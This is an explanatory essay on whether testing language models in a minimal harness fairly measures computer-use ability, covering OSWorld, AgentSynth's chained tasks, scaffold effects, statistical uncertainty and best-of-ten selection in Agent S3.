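# Whether bare language models give a fair measure of computer-use ability

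## How a language model is made to use a computer

A computer-use benchmark is a set of tasks for an AI system to complete on a real desktop or website, such as changing a browser setting or filling in a spreadsheet column. The system works through the same screen, mouse and keyboard that a person would use, and a program checks the result. Every such system contains a language model, which can only take in text and images and put out text, so it needs software to pass it the screen and turn its output into clicks. Researchers disagree about how much of that software belongs in a test. Some benchmark designers keep it to a minimum and report the result as the model's score. Critics answer that the same model does much better inside a well-built agent, or that nobody can measure the model apart from its software.

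Much of the evidence comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu, with everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client and the LibreOffice office suite. The computer is a virtual machine, simulated inside another computer, so every attempt can start from the same saved state and mistakes do no real damage. When an attempt ends, a script scores it by checking the final state of the relevant file or setting, regardless of the steps taken. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because the program no longer has the feature, and the system earns the point by reporting that the task can't be done.

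In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a repaired edition of the benchmark called OSWorld-Verified. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) says that about ten people spent some two months on roughly 300 reported problems, and that they mostly fixed faulty tasks by rewriting the checking script and leaving the task unchanged. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and may fail to start. The rules on the benchmark's official page (XLANG Lab, *OSWorld*) allow testers to drop them, which is why many results cover 361 tasks. A separate and harder benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, followed in June 2026. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to *OSWorld 2.0* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

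### One task, turn by turn

The original tasks are much shorter. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark, gives the example of a task that starts with a presentation open on the screen and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A person could do this in a few clicks.

A language model uses a computer through a harness, the code that runs the attempt. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a page of standing instructions, called the prompt. The model replies with an action. In the 2024 setup, the reply is a few lines of Python code that use pyautogui, a package that moves the mouse and presses keys.

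Suppose the presentation has ten slides and the strip of thumbnails on the left shows only the first six. A sensible first reply is code that moves the pointer over the strip and scrolls down. The harness extracts the code, runs it on the virtual machine and takes a new screenshot that shows slides 9 and 10. In the second turn, the model might return `click(120, 610)` to select slide 9, followed by a Shift-click on slide 10. If the third screenshot shows both thumbnails highlighted, the model can copy and paste them with `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` and `hotkey('ctrl', 'v')`. The screen then shows twelve slides, and the model returns the word DONE.

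At that point the harness stops prompting the model. It saves the presentation if the task requires it, fetches the file and passes it to the checking script. A complete attempt like this is called a rollout. A rollout also ends when the model returns FAIL, meaning that it judges the task impossible, or when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of turns the tester allows, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

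The numbers in `click(120, 610)` are positions on the screen in pixels. If the click lands on slide 8, the file ends up with the wrong copies and the task fails, even if the plan was good. Turning an intended action into the right position is called grounding. Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than 75 per cent of a sample of 550 failed rollouts.

They also describe the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*<sub>t</sub>. The model receives an observation *o*<sub>t</sub> and returns an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, which takes the computer to the state *s*<sub>t+1</sub>. At the end, a reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1. "Partially observable" means that the observation leaves out part of the state. For example, the first screenshot did not show slides 9 and 10, although they were in the file.

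### What the barest setup already contains

This loop has no planner, checker or special tools. It is about as close as anyone gets to testing a model by itself, though it still reflects many human decisions.

In the prompt, Xie and colleagues instruct the model to write pyautogui code and leave short pauses between actions. They forbid one pyautogui function that searches the screen for a given picture, because the model has no picture to give it. They ask for a short reflection on the screenshot and earlier actions before the code, and they tell the model not to declare failure easily. They also supply the computer's password, which some tasks require. A tester who left out the password or the line about declaring failure would be running a slightly different test, even though none of these instructions explains how to do a task such as duplicating slides.

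The action format is also a choice. *ComputerSD* (2026) shows replies in which the model opens a menu in LibreOffice Impress, the presentation program, with a structured command for a left click at coordinates (251, 68). *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven named operations, such as click, drag and scroll. Python code lets a model do more in one turn than either of these formats, since the model can put twenty keystrokes into a loop.

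A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness must resend anything the model needs to know about earlier turns. Xie and colleagues first tried sending a few worked examples and only the current screen. With screenshots as input, this solved 2.79 per cent of the tasks. They blamed the missing history and the form of the prompt, and switched to sending the three most recent observations and actions. It is hard to say how much the history itself contributed, because in a later test on a tenth of the tasks, adding more past turns brought no gain when the turns consisted of screenshots alone.

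Even the step budget affects the score. XLANG Lab ran OpenAI's o3 model on OSWorld-Verified with several step budgets, and the model's success rate ranged from 9.1 to 23.0 per cent.

### From the minimal loop to an agent system

Anything a harness adds beyond this minimum is a scaffold. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) would count even the minimal version as an agent, because it defines an agent as any model plus the harness that lets it act repeatedly. The additions differ a lot in kind, so it helps to arrange them as a ladder, from those that would help with any task to those that come close to doing the task.

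The first step up from the minimal loop adds general planning and checking, none of it specific to slides. The harness might call the model once to write a plan ("scroll to the end, select both slides, copy, paste") and again after each action to ask whether the screen looks as it should. Many scaffolds also split the work between two models, with one deciding what to do and another, better at grounding, finding the position on the screen. It matters whether the checking is built into software or only requested in the prompt. Wiedmann and colleagues, who tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, found that asking an agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it verified, whereas a dedicated verification tool changed this substantially.

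Extra tools change the task. *CUA-Universe* (2026) provides fourteen commands for Impress, including one that lets the model duplicate a slide without using thumbnails, the Shift key or coordinates. Jia and colleagues gave models 158 such tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software, and let each model choose at every step between a tool and an ordinary click. With 15 steps, o3's score rose from 8.3 to 20.4 per cent. With 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet's rose only from 40.1 to 43.3 per cent.

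Jia and colleagues obtained 72 candidate tools by having o3 write code that solved OSWorld's own tasks, and added 192 from existing collections. Reviewers then removed duplicates and any tool that served only one task. That was a sensible precaution, but a tool can be useful in the real world and still have been created to solve the benchmark's tasks.

Task-specific instructions go further in that direction. *EditPPT* (2026), a system for editing slides, includes a warning in its prompt that inserting a slide shifts the numbers of all the slides after it. In the running example, duplicating slide 9 first turns the old slide 10 into slide 11, and a model that has read the warning doesn't have to work this out. Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much of this help the agent received, from only the task, to the name of the right specialist program, to directions for calling it, to a full recipe.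 This information had a larger effect than anything else they varied, including the time allowed and the size of the model. Their tasks involved writing code, so the result may not carry over to clicking through menus, but it is a good reason to keep general scaffolds separate from task-specific ones.

The last addition is to make several attempts at the task. The harness starts each attempt from the same saved state, and a selector, usually another model, compares the outcomes and submits one. The selector has no access to the checking script and can choose badly. The method also needs several identical copies of the computer, so it works on a virtual machine but not on an office worker's laptop with a live mailbox.

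### Where "bare" stops

Strictly, a bare model is a general-purpose model in the minimal loop with a short general prompt, but usage varies. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for models without fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or agent-specific scaffolding. The official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard instead sorts systems by the channels they use. The copy kept by the company Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), has separate columns for whether a system used code as an extra way of acting, made several rollouts, or read the accessibility tree, a text listing of what is on the screen. Its table for models without the extra code and text channels includes models that developers trained specially for computer use, so a fine-tuned model can count as bare there but not under *AgentSynth*'s definition.

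The top entry in that table on 7 August 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0 per cent in a single run with a budget of 100 steps. The best system on the full board scored 90.2 per cent. The leaderboard treats the step budget as a setting to disclose, which seems right, but this means that "bare" covers quite different amounts of computing, since a model with 15 steps and one with 100 both count as bare.

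The terminal, the window in which a user types commands, makes the border even harder to draw. A model in the minimal loop can open one with a keyboard shortcut. The OSWorld paper of 2024 describes a successful rollout in which the model did this and removed the subtitles from a video with two commands. When a scaffold provides a terminal as a tool, the model can type the same commands and get the output as text instead of having to read it from a screenshot. This is outside help for someone testing whether a model can operate a graphical screen, but someone who only wants the subtitles removed would see it as a better connection between the model and the computer.

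### Scaffolding and training

Unlike scaffolding, training changes the model itself by adjusting the numerical weights that determine its output. The improved model can then run in the same minimal loop as before. In *ComputerSD*, the menu clicks for a task to set up automatic saving every three minutes come from a model trained this way, though the form of its replies doesn't show it.

XLANG Lab sorts its entries into three types. General models have many uses and need only a prompt to operate a computer. Specialised models have been trained for that one job. Agentic frameworks organise one or more models of either kind into a workflow. In its 2025 review, the lab attributed the success of two specialised models, UI-TARS and OpenCUA, mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. At the time, UI-TARS scored 40.0 per cent, slightly below the general model Claude 4 Sonnet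 at 43.9 per cent.

A company that connects a model to its own software gets the benefit of the model's training, which is stored in the weights, but not of a scaffold that someone else wrote and kept. Running two general models in the same minimal loop removes differences in scaffolding but not in training, and a general model may have had a great deal of practice at computer use or hardly any. A higher bare score may therefore reflect broader ability or just more practice on similar screens.

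### Fair to whom, and as a measure of what?

Whether a bare score is fair depends on who is asking. A developer will object to a prompt or action format that happens to suit a rival's model. An office manager choosing an assistant cares about the whole product, including the scaffold, and has little use for a score that no product would produce. A benchmark author may only want to know whether the tasks are hard. Someone worried about misuse needs to know the most the model can do after serious elicitation, meaning the effort to get its best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. A low score from a minimal loop should not reassure them much.

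Whether it is fair to test a bare model depends just as much on what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a model misses slide 9 by a few pixels in the minimal loop, then does the job at once when it has a command for duplicating slides. The failure is evidence about its grounding, and the success is evidence about its ability to understand the request and pick the right command. Averaging the two results would not give the model's "real" ability at computer use, and neither result alone settles how well it would do in a program that nobody has written commands for.

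## The case for testing bare models

A benchmark author who wants to know whether a set of tasks is hard has a simple argument for testing bare models. It has three steps:

1. Every model runs in the same thin harness with the same short prompt, so no model gains from better engineering than its rivals had.
2. Any differences that remain come from the models and the tasks.
3. If one model succeeds less often at one level of tasks than at the level below, the tasks must have become harder.

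The first step is true almost by definition. The second takes more than simple subtraction, because a harness that is the same for everyone can still suit some tasks better than others, and most of the argument's problems come from this. Still, testing bare models keeps researchers from crediting a model with work that its scaffold did, a mistake they have made more than once.

### Whose ability is in the score?

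An early warning came from programming, where Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three elaborate agents with crude baselines in *AI Agents That Matter*. They reran the agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems. The agents debugged their own code, searched through alternative solutions or had the model reflect on its mistakes. One baseline asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests supplied with the problem. Another did the same while raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

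Retrying with a rising temperature was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50 per cent more to run, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Many researchers had credited planning and reflection for the agents' high scores without checking whether plain retrying would do as well. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which presents a method for comparing versions of coding agents, still cites the retrying result as evidence that repeated sampling can confuse comparisons between agent designs.

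The lesson applies only partly to computer use. Retrying worked because the model's code could be run against example tests, and a half-edited presentation has no equivalent tests. The baselines were also small scaffolds themselves. The result supports a rule that anyone proposing an elaborate scaffold should first show what a simple setup achieves. Under that rule, the bare score serves as a control rather than a definitive measure of the model.

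The case for bare testing is stronger where a scaffold contains its engineers' knowledge of the tasks. In 2024 STeP was the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. It scored 35.8 per cent, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To reach a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This made sense for the developers, who were studying how to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, but it made the 35.8 per cent a poor measure of the language model's own skill at finding its way around websites.

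Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a starker case in their own benchmark. The task was to collect trade records, page by page, from a data service that sometimes failed. The scaffold's code retried failed requests, moved through the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude, models from different companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

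The scoring was also faulty because it rewarded well-formed output whether or not the records were real. The researchers then gave the decisions back to the models and compared the submissions with the true records. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0 to 0.974. Neither change was enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model's ability only if the harness lets the model make every decision the claim covers. A minimal computer-use loop meets this condition about as well as any setup could.

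Testing without a scaffold also has a drawback, as the same experiment shows. The models also had to write out the whole cleaned set of records themselves, so a weak model's zero could mean that it handled the faults badly or only that it failed at the copying. A bare model has to do every part of a task, including routine parts that the test isn't meant to measure. In computer use, clicking accurately is often one of those parts.

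The remaining reasons for bare testing are practical. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that running one coding agent once on the more than 2,000 tasks of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, at that agent's limit of $4 a task. They thought this expense might explain why agent results so rarely included error bars. When they repeated some published evaluations five times, many of the published scores were higher than the best of their five runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) adds that developers must pay again for each system they compare and after every change to the prompt, scaffold or model. A minimal loop saves money by calling one model once per turn, and another laboratory can copy it from a page of instructions. The savings improve the evidence only if the tester spends them on more tasks or runs.

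### AgentSynth

AgentSynth makes the isolation argument in nearly pure form. Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released the benchmark in 2025 and later revised it. (The first author, Jingxu Xie, is not the Xie who led the OSWorld paper.) The researchers mainly wanted to produce computer-use tasks cheaply and automatically, at a difficulty they could set in advance.

The method relies on a long job being easier to do in small pieces than to work out from a single instruction. A language model first receives a short description of an imaginary user and proposes a simple task for that person. For a senior student at Kentucky Wesleyan College, for example, the first task is to search for the college's 2024 academic calendar in Chrome. Another part of the system carries out the task on an OSWorld virtual machine, with a limit of ten steps. A checking model then reviews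 the screenshots. If the attempt only partly succeeded, another model rewrites the task description to match what happened.

The system next proposes a follow-up that builds on the current state of the screen, and the process repeats. The student's later subtasks are to find the graduation date, open the Calendar application, scroll to the right month, create an event with a note about bringing a gown, and add a reminder for the day before. Finally, a summarising model writes tasks at different levels, with the first *n* subtasks summarised as a single instruction at level *n*. Level 1 therefore requires only the search, while level 6 requires the date, the event, the note and the reminder.

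This produced over 6,000 tasks at about 60 cents per chain of six. Between level 1 and level 6, the average task length rises from 5 steps to 45, the number of applications from 1.2 to 3.3, and the longest gap between reading a piece of information and using it from 2 steps to 18. At every level, about 40 per cent of tasks require close visual discrimination.

Xie and colleagues also checked that the chaining was responsible for the difficulty. They asked a model to write long tasks in one go and kept only those that the system could then complete. The system completed 64 per cent of the easy tasks and 11 per cent of the hard ones. The hard tasks they kept were easier than AgentSynth's level 6: a strong agent solved 48 per cent of them, against 14 per cent at level 6. Chaining keeps a benchmark from filling up with tasks that current systems can solve, which tends to happen when each task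 has to be solved whole before it can be included.

For the main evaluation, the researchers drew 50 tasks from each level and gave them to four bare models. They left out scaffolding and fine-tuning to "isolate the role of the underlying language model" and to focus on the difficulty of the tasks. They call the result "a lower bound on performance".

The prompt lists eight pyautogui functions for actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, along with a command to wait. It tells the model to work out screen coordinates itself and to return its thoughts, some code and, when it has finished, the word DONE. On each turn the harness adds the task, the model's earlier thoughts and the current screenshot. The prompt doesn't give the screen size, which is 1920 by 1080 pixels, or include earlier screenshots. The paper's description of the setup mentions a history of actions, but the printed prompt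 has a slot only for thoughts.

All four models did poorly. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 18 per cent of the tasks at level 1 and 4 per cent at levels 5 and 6. GPT-4.1 solved nothing beyond level 3. At level 6 only o4-mini and Claude 3.7 scored above zero. People who tried 20 of the level 6 tasks completed 70 per cent of them.

The first failure Xie and colleagues describe is inaccurate clicking. A model would correctly choose to press Save but then miss the button or hit an advertisement instead, and it often repeated the same bad click. Models also misread the screen and lost track of what they had done, for example by repeatedly trying to save a file that was already saved. Once stuck, they seldom tried another approach.

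### The rerun with scaffolds

The revised paper puts some of the same models into Agent S3, a published scaffold that adds planning and checks on intermediate steps. At level 1, success roughly doubled for o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and it stayed above the bare results at the other levels. Agent S2.5, which has a simpler form of self-checking, gave similar gains. The researchers report these S3 results in full for two models, as percentages of tasks solved:

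| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with Agent S3 | 36 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 with Agent S3 | 62 | 32 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 14 |

Scores still fall between level 1 and level 6, which is a good sign for the benchmark. They also fell when Xie and colleagues rebuilt the tasks with three other models in place of GPT-4.1 as the generator. On those tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 56 to 60 per cent at level 1 and 12 to 16 per cent at level 6.

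Most of the fall across the six levels comes between levels 1 and 3, and success declines slowly after that. If GPT-5.1 had an independent 62 per cent chance on each subtask, it would complete six in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.62<sup>6</sup>), yet it managed 14 per cent. Either success on one subtask makes success on the next more likely, or some chains are much easier than others, or the summaries leave out part of the work. For example, the student's level 5 instruction no longer mentions scrolling through the calendar month by month. Whatever the reason, the fall doesn't prove a special weakness at long tasks, because independent chances of failure on each subtask would have produced a steeper one.

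These results all come from models from 2025. The best score without extra channels on OSWorld-Verified, which has different tasks, has since reached 86.0 per cent. The AgentSynth scores are still useful as evidence about the testing method, but they don't measure how well current models use computers.

### When a shared harness isolates difficulty

The second step of the isolation argument can be written as an equation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the result of an agent test into contributions from the task, the model and the scaffold, plus the ways in which these interact. For this purpose the minimal loop counts as one scaffold among others. With some simplification, and with *T*, *M* and *S* for task, model and scaffold:

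log-odds of success = baseline + *T* + *M* + *S* + *TM* + *TS* + *MS*

The log-odds of a success rate *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is convenient because percentages get squeezed together near 0 and 100. The single letters are general effects, such as some tasks being easier than others whatever the model or scaffold. The pairs of letters are interactions. *MS* is large if a scaffold suits one model better than another, and *TS* is large if it helps with some tasks more than with others. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies a similar split to medical tasks, also separates out the variation between repeated runs of the same model in the same harness.

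Now compare one model's results at levels 1 and 6 in one scaffold. The model, the scaffold and the fit between them are the same at both levels, so *M*, *S* and *MS* drop out. This leaves:

fall in log-odds = (*T*<sub>1</sub> − *T*<sub>6</sub>) + (*TM*<sub>1</sub> − *TM*<sub>6</sub>) + (*TS*<sub>1</sub> − *TS*<sub>6</sub>)

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty that the benchmark author wants to measure. The second is the model's own pattern of strengths, much of which will average out if several models are tested. The third is a problem because it vanishes only if the minimal loop helps or hinders equally at both levels. Testing more models or tasks won't remove it, since every model ran in the same loop. With a single scaffold, *T* and *TS* always appear together, so no calculation can separate them. A shared harness is fair to the models in that they all get the same one, but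 it may still favor some tasks over others.

Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when its overall score doesn't improve. Their evidence comes from 22 agent benchmarks, most of which don't test desktop use.

The two aims that Xie and colleagues give for using bare models therefore need different assumptions. *TS* must be small to compare tasks, and *MS* must be small to compare models. A result that satisfies one condition may well violate the other.

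AgentSynth gives two reasons to expect that the minimal loop hurts more at the higher levels. One is that the model has little memory, because it sees only the current screenshot and its own earlier thoughts. If it reads the graduation date and doesn't write it down, the date is gone from its input as soon as the screen changes. This hardly matters when it needs the date two steps later, but at level 6 the gap can be 18 steps.

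The other is clicking, which GPT-4.1 did not have to do itself when the system generated the tasks. It described the next action in words, and a second OpenAI model trained for computer use turned the description into coordinates. Xie and colleagues paired the models because GPT-4.1 was good at planning and the second model was more accurate on the screen. The proof that a task was feasible came from this pair working on one subtask at a time, but in the test each bare model had to do both jobs alone, working from the full instruction.

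A made-up example shows how missed clicks can steepen the fall in scores as tasks get harder. Clicks account for 59 per cent of the actions in AgentSynth's data, or about 3 clicks in a typical level 1 task and 27 at level 6. Suppose a model's planning succeeds 20 per cent of the time at both levels, and a single missed click ruins the attempt. A bare model that hits its target 97 per cent of the time would score 18 per cent at level 1 and 9 per cent at level 6. With a specialist that hits 99.5 per cent of the time, the scores would be 20 and 17 per cent. Planning is equally hard at both levels, so most of the fall in the bare model's scores comes from the missing specialist. Needing more clicks is arguably part of what makes a task hard, but the measured difficulty then depends partly on how well the system under test can click, and a system that clicks more accurately would show a smaller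 gap between the levels.

Even the instructions differed. The planner that helped to generate the tasks was told to find a new approach if similar actions had failed several times, and the specialist was told not to click on advertisements. The bare models' prompt contains neither instruction, and their failures include both repeating failed actions and clicking on advertisements. It's unclear how much the extra instructions would have helped, since a request to verify did little to change the behaviour of Wiedmann and colleagues' coding agents.

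Measuring *TS* requires changing the scaffold, as the rerun did. Success fell from level 1 to level 6 with Agent S3 and S2.5 as well as in the bare loop, so the minimal loop can't fully explain the decline. Xie and colleagues also tried their method on a web benchmark that presents pages as text with numbered elements, so the model doesn't need coordinates. GPT-4.1 solved 40 per cent of the benchmark's original tasks and 12.9 per cent of the chained ones. It seems safe to say that chaining makes tasks harder, but the measured increase in difficulty varies with the scaffold.

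### What fifty tasks can show

Fifty tasks per level is a small sample. When a model solves *k* of *n* tasks, so that *p* = *k*/*n*, a standard way to get a 95 per cent range for its true success rate is the Wilson interval:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

For o4-mini at level 6, which solved 2 of 50, this gives roughly 1 to 14 per cent. At level 1 it solved 9 of 50, which gives an overlapping range of roughly 10 to 31 per cent. If the levels were equally hard for o4-mini, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The other bare models all declined too, which makes the fall more believable, but the size of any one model's fall is very uncertain. The human result is also uncertain, since 14 of 20 is compatible with anything from about 48 to 85 per cent.

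The automatic checker also adds some uncertainty. In a sample of 100 tasks and attempts from the generating system, it agreed with human judgement 89 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would misjudge five or six of 50 attempts. Some of those errors would cancel out, but a few could substantially change a score based on two successes.

The evidence is clearer with the scaffold. If the rerun also used 50 tasks per level, as the even percentages suggest, GPT-4.1 with Agent S3 went from 18 successes to 5. The ranges, about 24 to 50 per cent and 4 to 21 per cent, no longer overlap. The gap is wider for GPT-5.1. This weakens the isolation argument. The bare setup was meant to reveal how difficult the tasks are, but it pushed the scores so close to zero that they had little room to fall. GPT-4.1 alone scored zero at levels 4, 5 and 6, so its results can't show whether level 6 is harder than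 level 4. To see differences in difficulty, a benchmark author needs systems that succeed fairly often, whether because the model is strong or because it has help.

The same lack of precision makes it hard to tell where the scaffold helped most. At level 1 it roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score to 36 per cent, a gain of perhaps 18 points, and at level 6 it raised the score from 0 to 10 per cent. The scaffold therefore added more points on the easy tasks, though it may have raised the score by a larger ratio on the hard ones. That ratio could be anything from modest to very large, because a score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 per cent.

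### What a lower bound is worth

Xie and colleagues are right that a bare score is a lower bound. If a model's true success rate is 4 per cent in the minimal loop, its best rate across all scaffolds must be at least 4 per cent, because the tester can always go back to the minimal loop. But the success rate with any scaffold is a lower bound in the same way, whether the scaffold is Agent S3 or a badly written prompt that confuses the model, so this is not a particular advantage of the bare setup.

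Nobody knows how far a bare model's score falls below the best it could reach with a scaffold, because testing more scaffolds can only raise the lower bound on that best score. Agent S3 increased GPT-4.1's result at level 6 from 0 to 10 per cent, so the bare score was probably too low by at least several points, but a better scaffold might have reached 12 per cent or 60. The human score of 70 per cent isn't an upper limit, since a system could do better than those people did.

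The best attainable score isn't well defined until testers decide what a scaffold may contain. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100 per cent on many agent benchmarks. They also cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost zero on the first try to over 15 per cent with a thousand attempts and over 30 per cent with a million. A useful definition has to exclude scaffolds that contain the answers and set a limit on cost. Testers who set different limits will find different gaps between the same bare score and the best attainable one.

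The observed score of 4 per cent for o4-mini at level 6 could also be partly luck. The data support a lower bound of about 1 per cent, the bottom of the range.

A lower bound shows that a model can do at least a certain amount. Low benchmark scores usually lead people to claim that it can do no more, which a lower bound can't support. Xie and colleagues conclude from the near-zero results at the top levels that current models are far from general competence at realistic computer tasks. The bare scores don't establish this, because the same models might do much better in another setup. The rerun is better evidence for the conclusion, since GPT-5.1 with a serious scaffold still failed 86 per cent of the level 6 tasks, though that result is also a lower bound on what GPT-5.1 could have done.

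## The case that bare scores understate ability

A bare score gives a lower bound on ability, and people who distrust such scores expect the true level to be much higher. They argue that an ability is what a system can do under good conditions. A bare test adds demands that aren't part of the ability being measured, such as working out pixel positions or remembering things without notes. Those demands may cause a model to fail, so a failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

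The argument uses the distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky made famous in linguistics. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* describes competence as "what one can do under amenable conditions" and performance as what one actually does when outside factors interfere. In its extreme example, a person whose view is blocked can't read the page but hasn't lost the ability to read.

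Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in a 2020 paper, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. According to the summary in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone argued that differences in how testers give a task to people and to machines may keep a score from reflecting competence. In computer use, for example, a person duplicating slides points at a thumbnail with a mouse, while a bare model has to write out the thumbnail's screen coordinates.

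### Testing the idea on language models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether a task's auxiliary demands hide what a model can do. They took the term "task demands" from developmental psychology, where researchers argue that children sometimes fail a test because they misunderstand the question or can't hold enough in memory.

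Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same skill in 13 models. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, $3. For grammar, the demanding version was to ask the model which of two sentences was more correct, and the other was to check which sentence had the higher probability.

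Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. The shrinking was statistically clear for number patterns, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for the puzzles. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

The puzzles show that an undemanding test can overstate a model's ability. Some small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting wrong one but strongly preferred some other, odd answer to both. A test that offered only the first two answers gave these models credit for one they would seldom have written themselves.

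These tests were text-only, and the models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and no training after the initial stage. The results support the principle that a harder test format can hide an ability, but they can't show how much a screenshot-and-click format hides in a current model.

### Is clicking part of using a computer?

Hu and Frank informally define a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the capacity a test is meant to measure. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, because the person must also interpret a story.

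Whether clicking resembles the larger numbers or the word problems depends on what someone is claiming about the model. Clicking is an added demand if the claim is that the model understands a request to duplicate two slides and knows which operations achieve it. If the claim is that the model can operate a program through its screen, clicking is part of the ability, and a test without it measures something else. The second claim is closer to what most people mean by using a computer, since we wouldn't say that someone who keeps missing the Save button is good at it.

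Even so, a bare test can make clicking needlessly hard. AgentSynth's prompt, for example, omits the screen size. Adding it would remove that obstacle, and the model would still have to find the button itself. Letting a model keep notes is similar. A person who reads a graduation date can write it down, and a model allowed to do the same must still work out which date to write.

The comparison with Hu and Frank's experiment is weaker when a scaffold does some of the work itself. Their comparison of the probabilities of two answers used only what was already in the model, whereas a scaffold might add a second model that finds buttons, or a recipe for the task. One useful check is whether the addition would help a system that lacked the ability being tested. A recipe might help a model that had misunderstood the request, but blank paper wouldn't. A specialist in finding buttons would help a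 model that couldn't find them, so success with the specialist is almost no evidence of the model's own grounding.

### How Agent S3 works

Agent S3, the scaffold used in AgentSynth's rerun, is a good example of what such additions can achieve. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed it from an earlier scaffold, Agent S2, in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*.

On each turn, the main model receives the task, the current screenshot and the history of its earlier actions. It can act on the screen or pass some or all of the task to a coding agent. The coding agent writes a short program, runs it on the virtual machine, reads the output and any error messages, and tries again, for up to 20 steps. For the ten-slide presentation, the coding agent could edit the file directly without using the thumbnails.

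When the coding agent stops, another model call summarises its work and lists what to check. The main model is prompted never to trust the coding agent's output alone. It has to close and reopen the program, because an open window may still show the old version, and then confirm on the screen that the file now has twelve slides.

Agent S2 had no coding agent. It had a manager that divided the task into subgoals and a worker that carried them out. Agent S3 has no manager, so the main model can change its plan at any turn. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several versions on 361 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 100 steps:

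| System with GPT-5 | Tasks solved (%) | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8 | 74 |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9 | 41 |
| Agent S3 | 62.6 | 35 |
| Agent S3, choosing one of ten rollouts | 69.9 | over 350 |

GPT-5 scored 21 points higher in the table's bottom row than in its top row. But none of the rows is a bare run, so the table doesn't show how far a bare score would have understated GPT-5's ability.

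Removing the manager cut the number of calls by nearly half and raised the score by 9 points, which shows that a scaffold can hinder a model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that current models can keep track of a short plan without a separate planner, and that a manager's subgoals sometimes go out of date. A scaffold that makes a model follow an outdated plan also places an added demand on it. The case against bare scores therefore can't rest on the idea that more scaffolding always reveals more ability.

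### Choosing among ten attempts

The last row of the table depends on a method called Behavior Judge. The harness first runs ten rollouts. For every action in a rollout, a model compares the screenshots before and after and writes down what changed. To help the model, the software marks the click on the first screenshot and supplies an enlarged view of the same area from the second. In the slide task, the notes might show that slides 9 and 10 were highlighted before the copy command in one attempt, and slides 8 and 9 in another.

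The notes, together with the first and last screenshots, form a short account of the rollout. A judging model then reads all ten accounts and picks one in a single multiple-choice question.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this can raise scores so much. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

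1 − (1 − 0.3)<sup>10</sup> = 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.97

The score still depends on the selector, even when the model's ability on each attempt stays the same. A selector that picks at random will succeed 30 per cent of the time, the same as a single attempt. A selector that picks a successful attempt in 78 per cent of the cases where one exists will succeed about 76 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.78). Only a perfect selector will reach 97 per cent.

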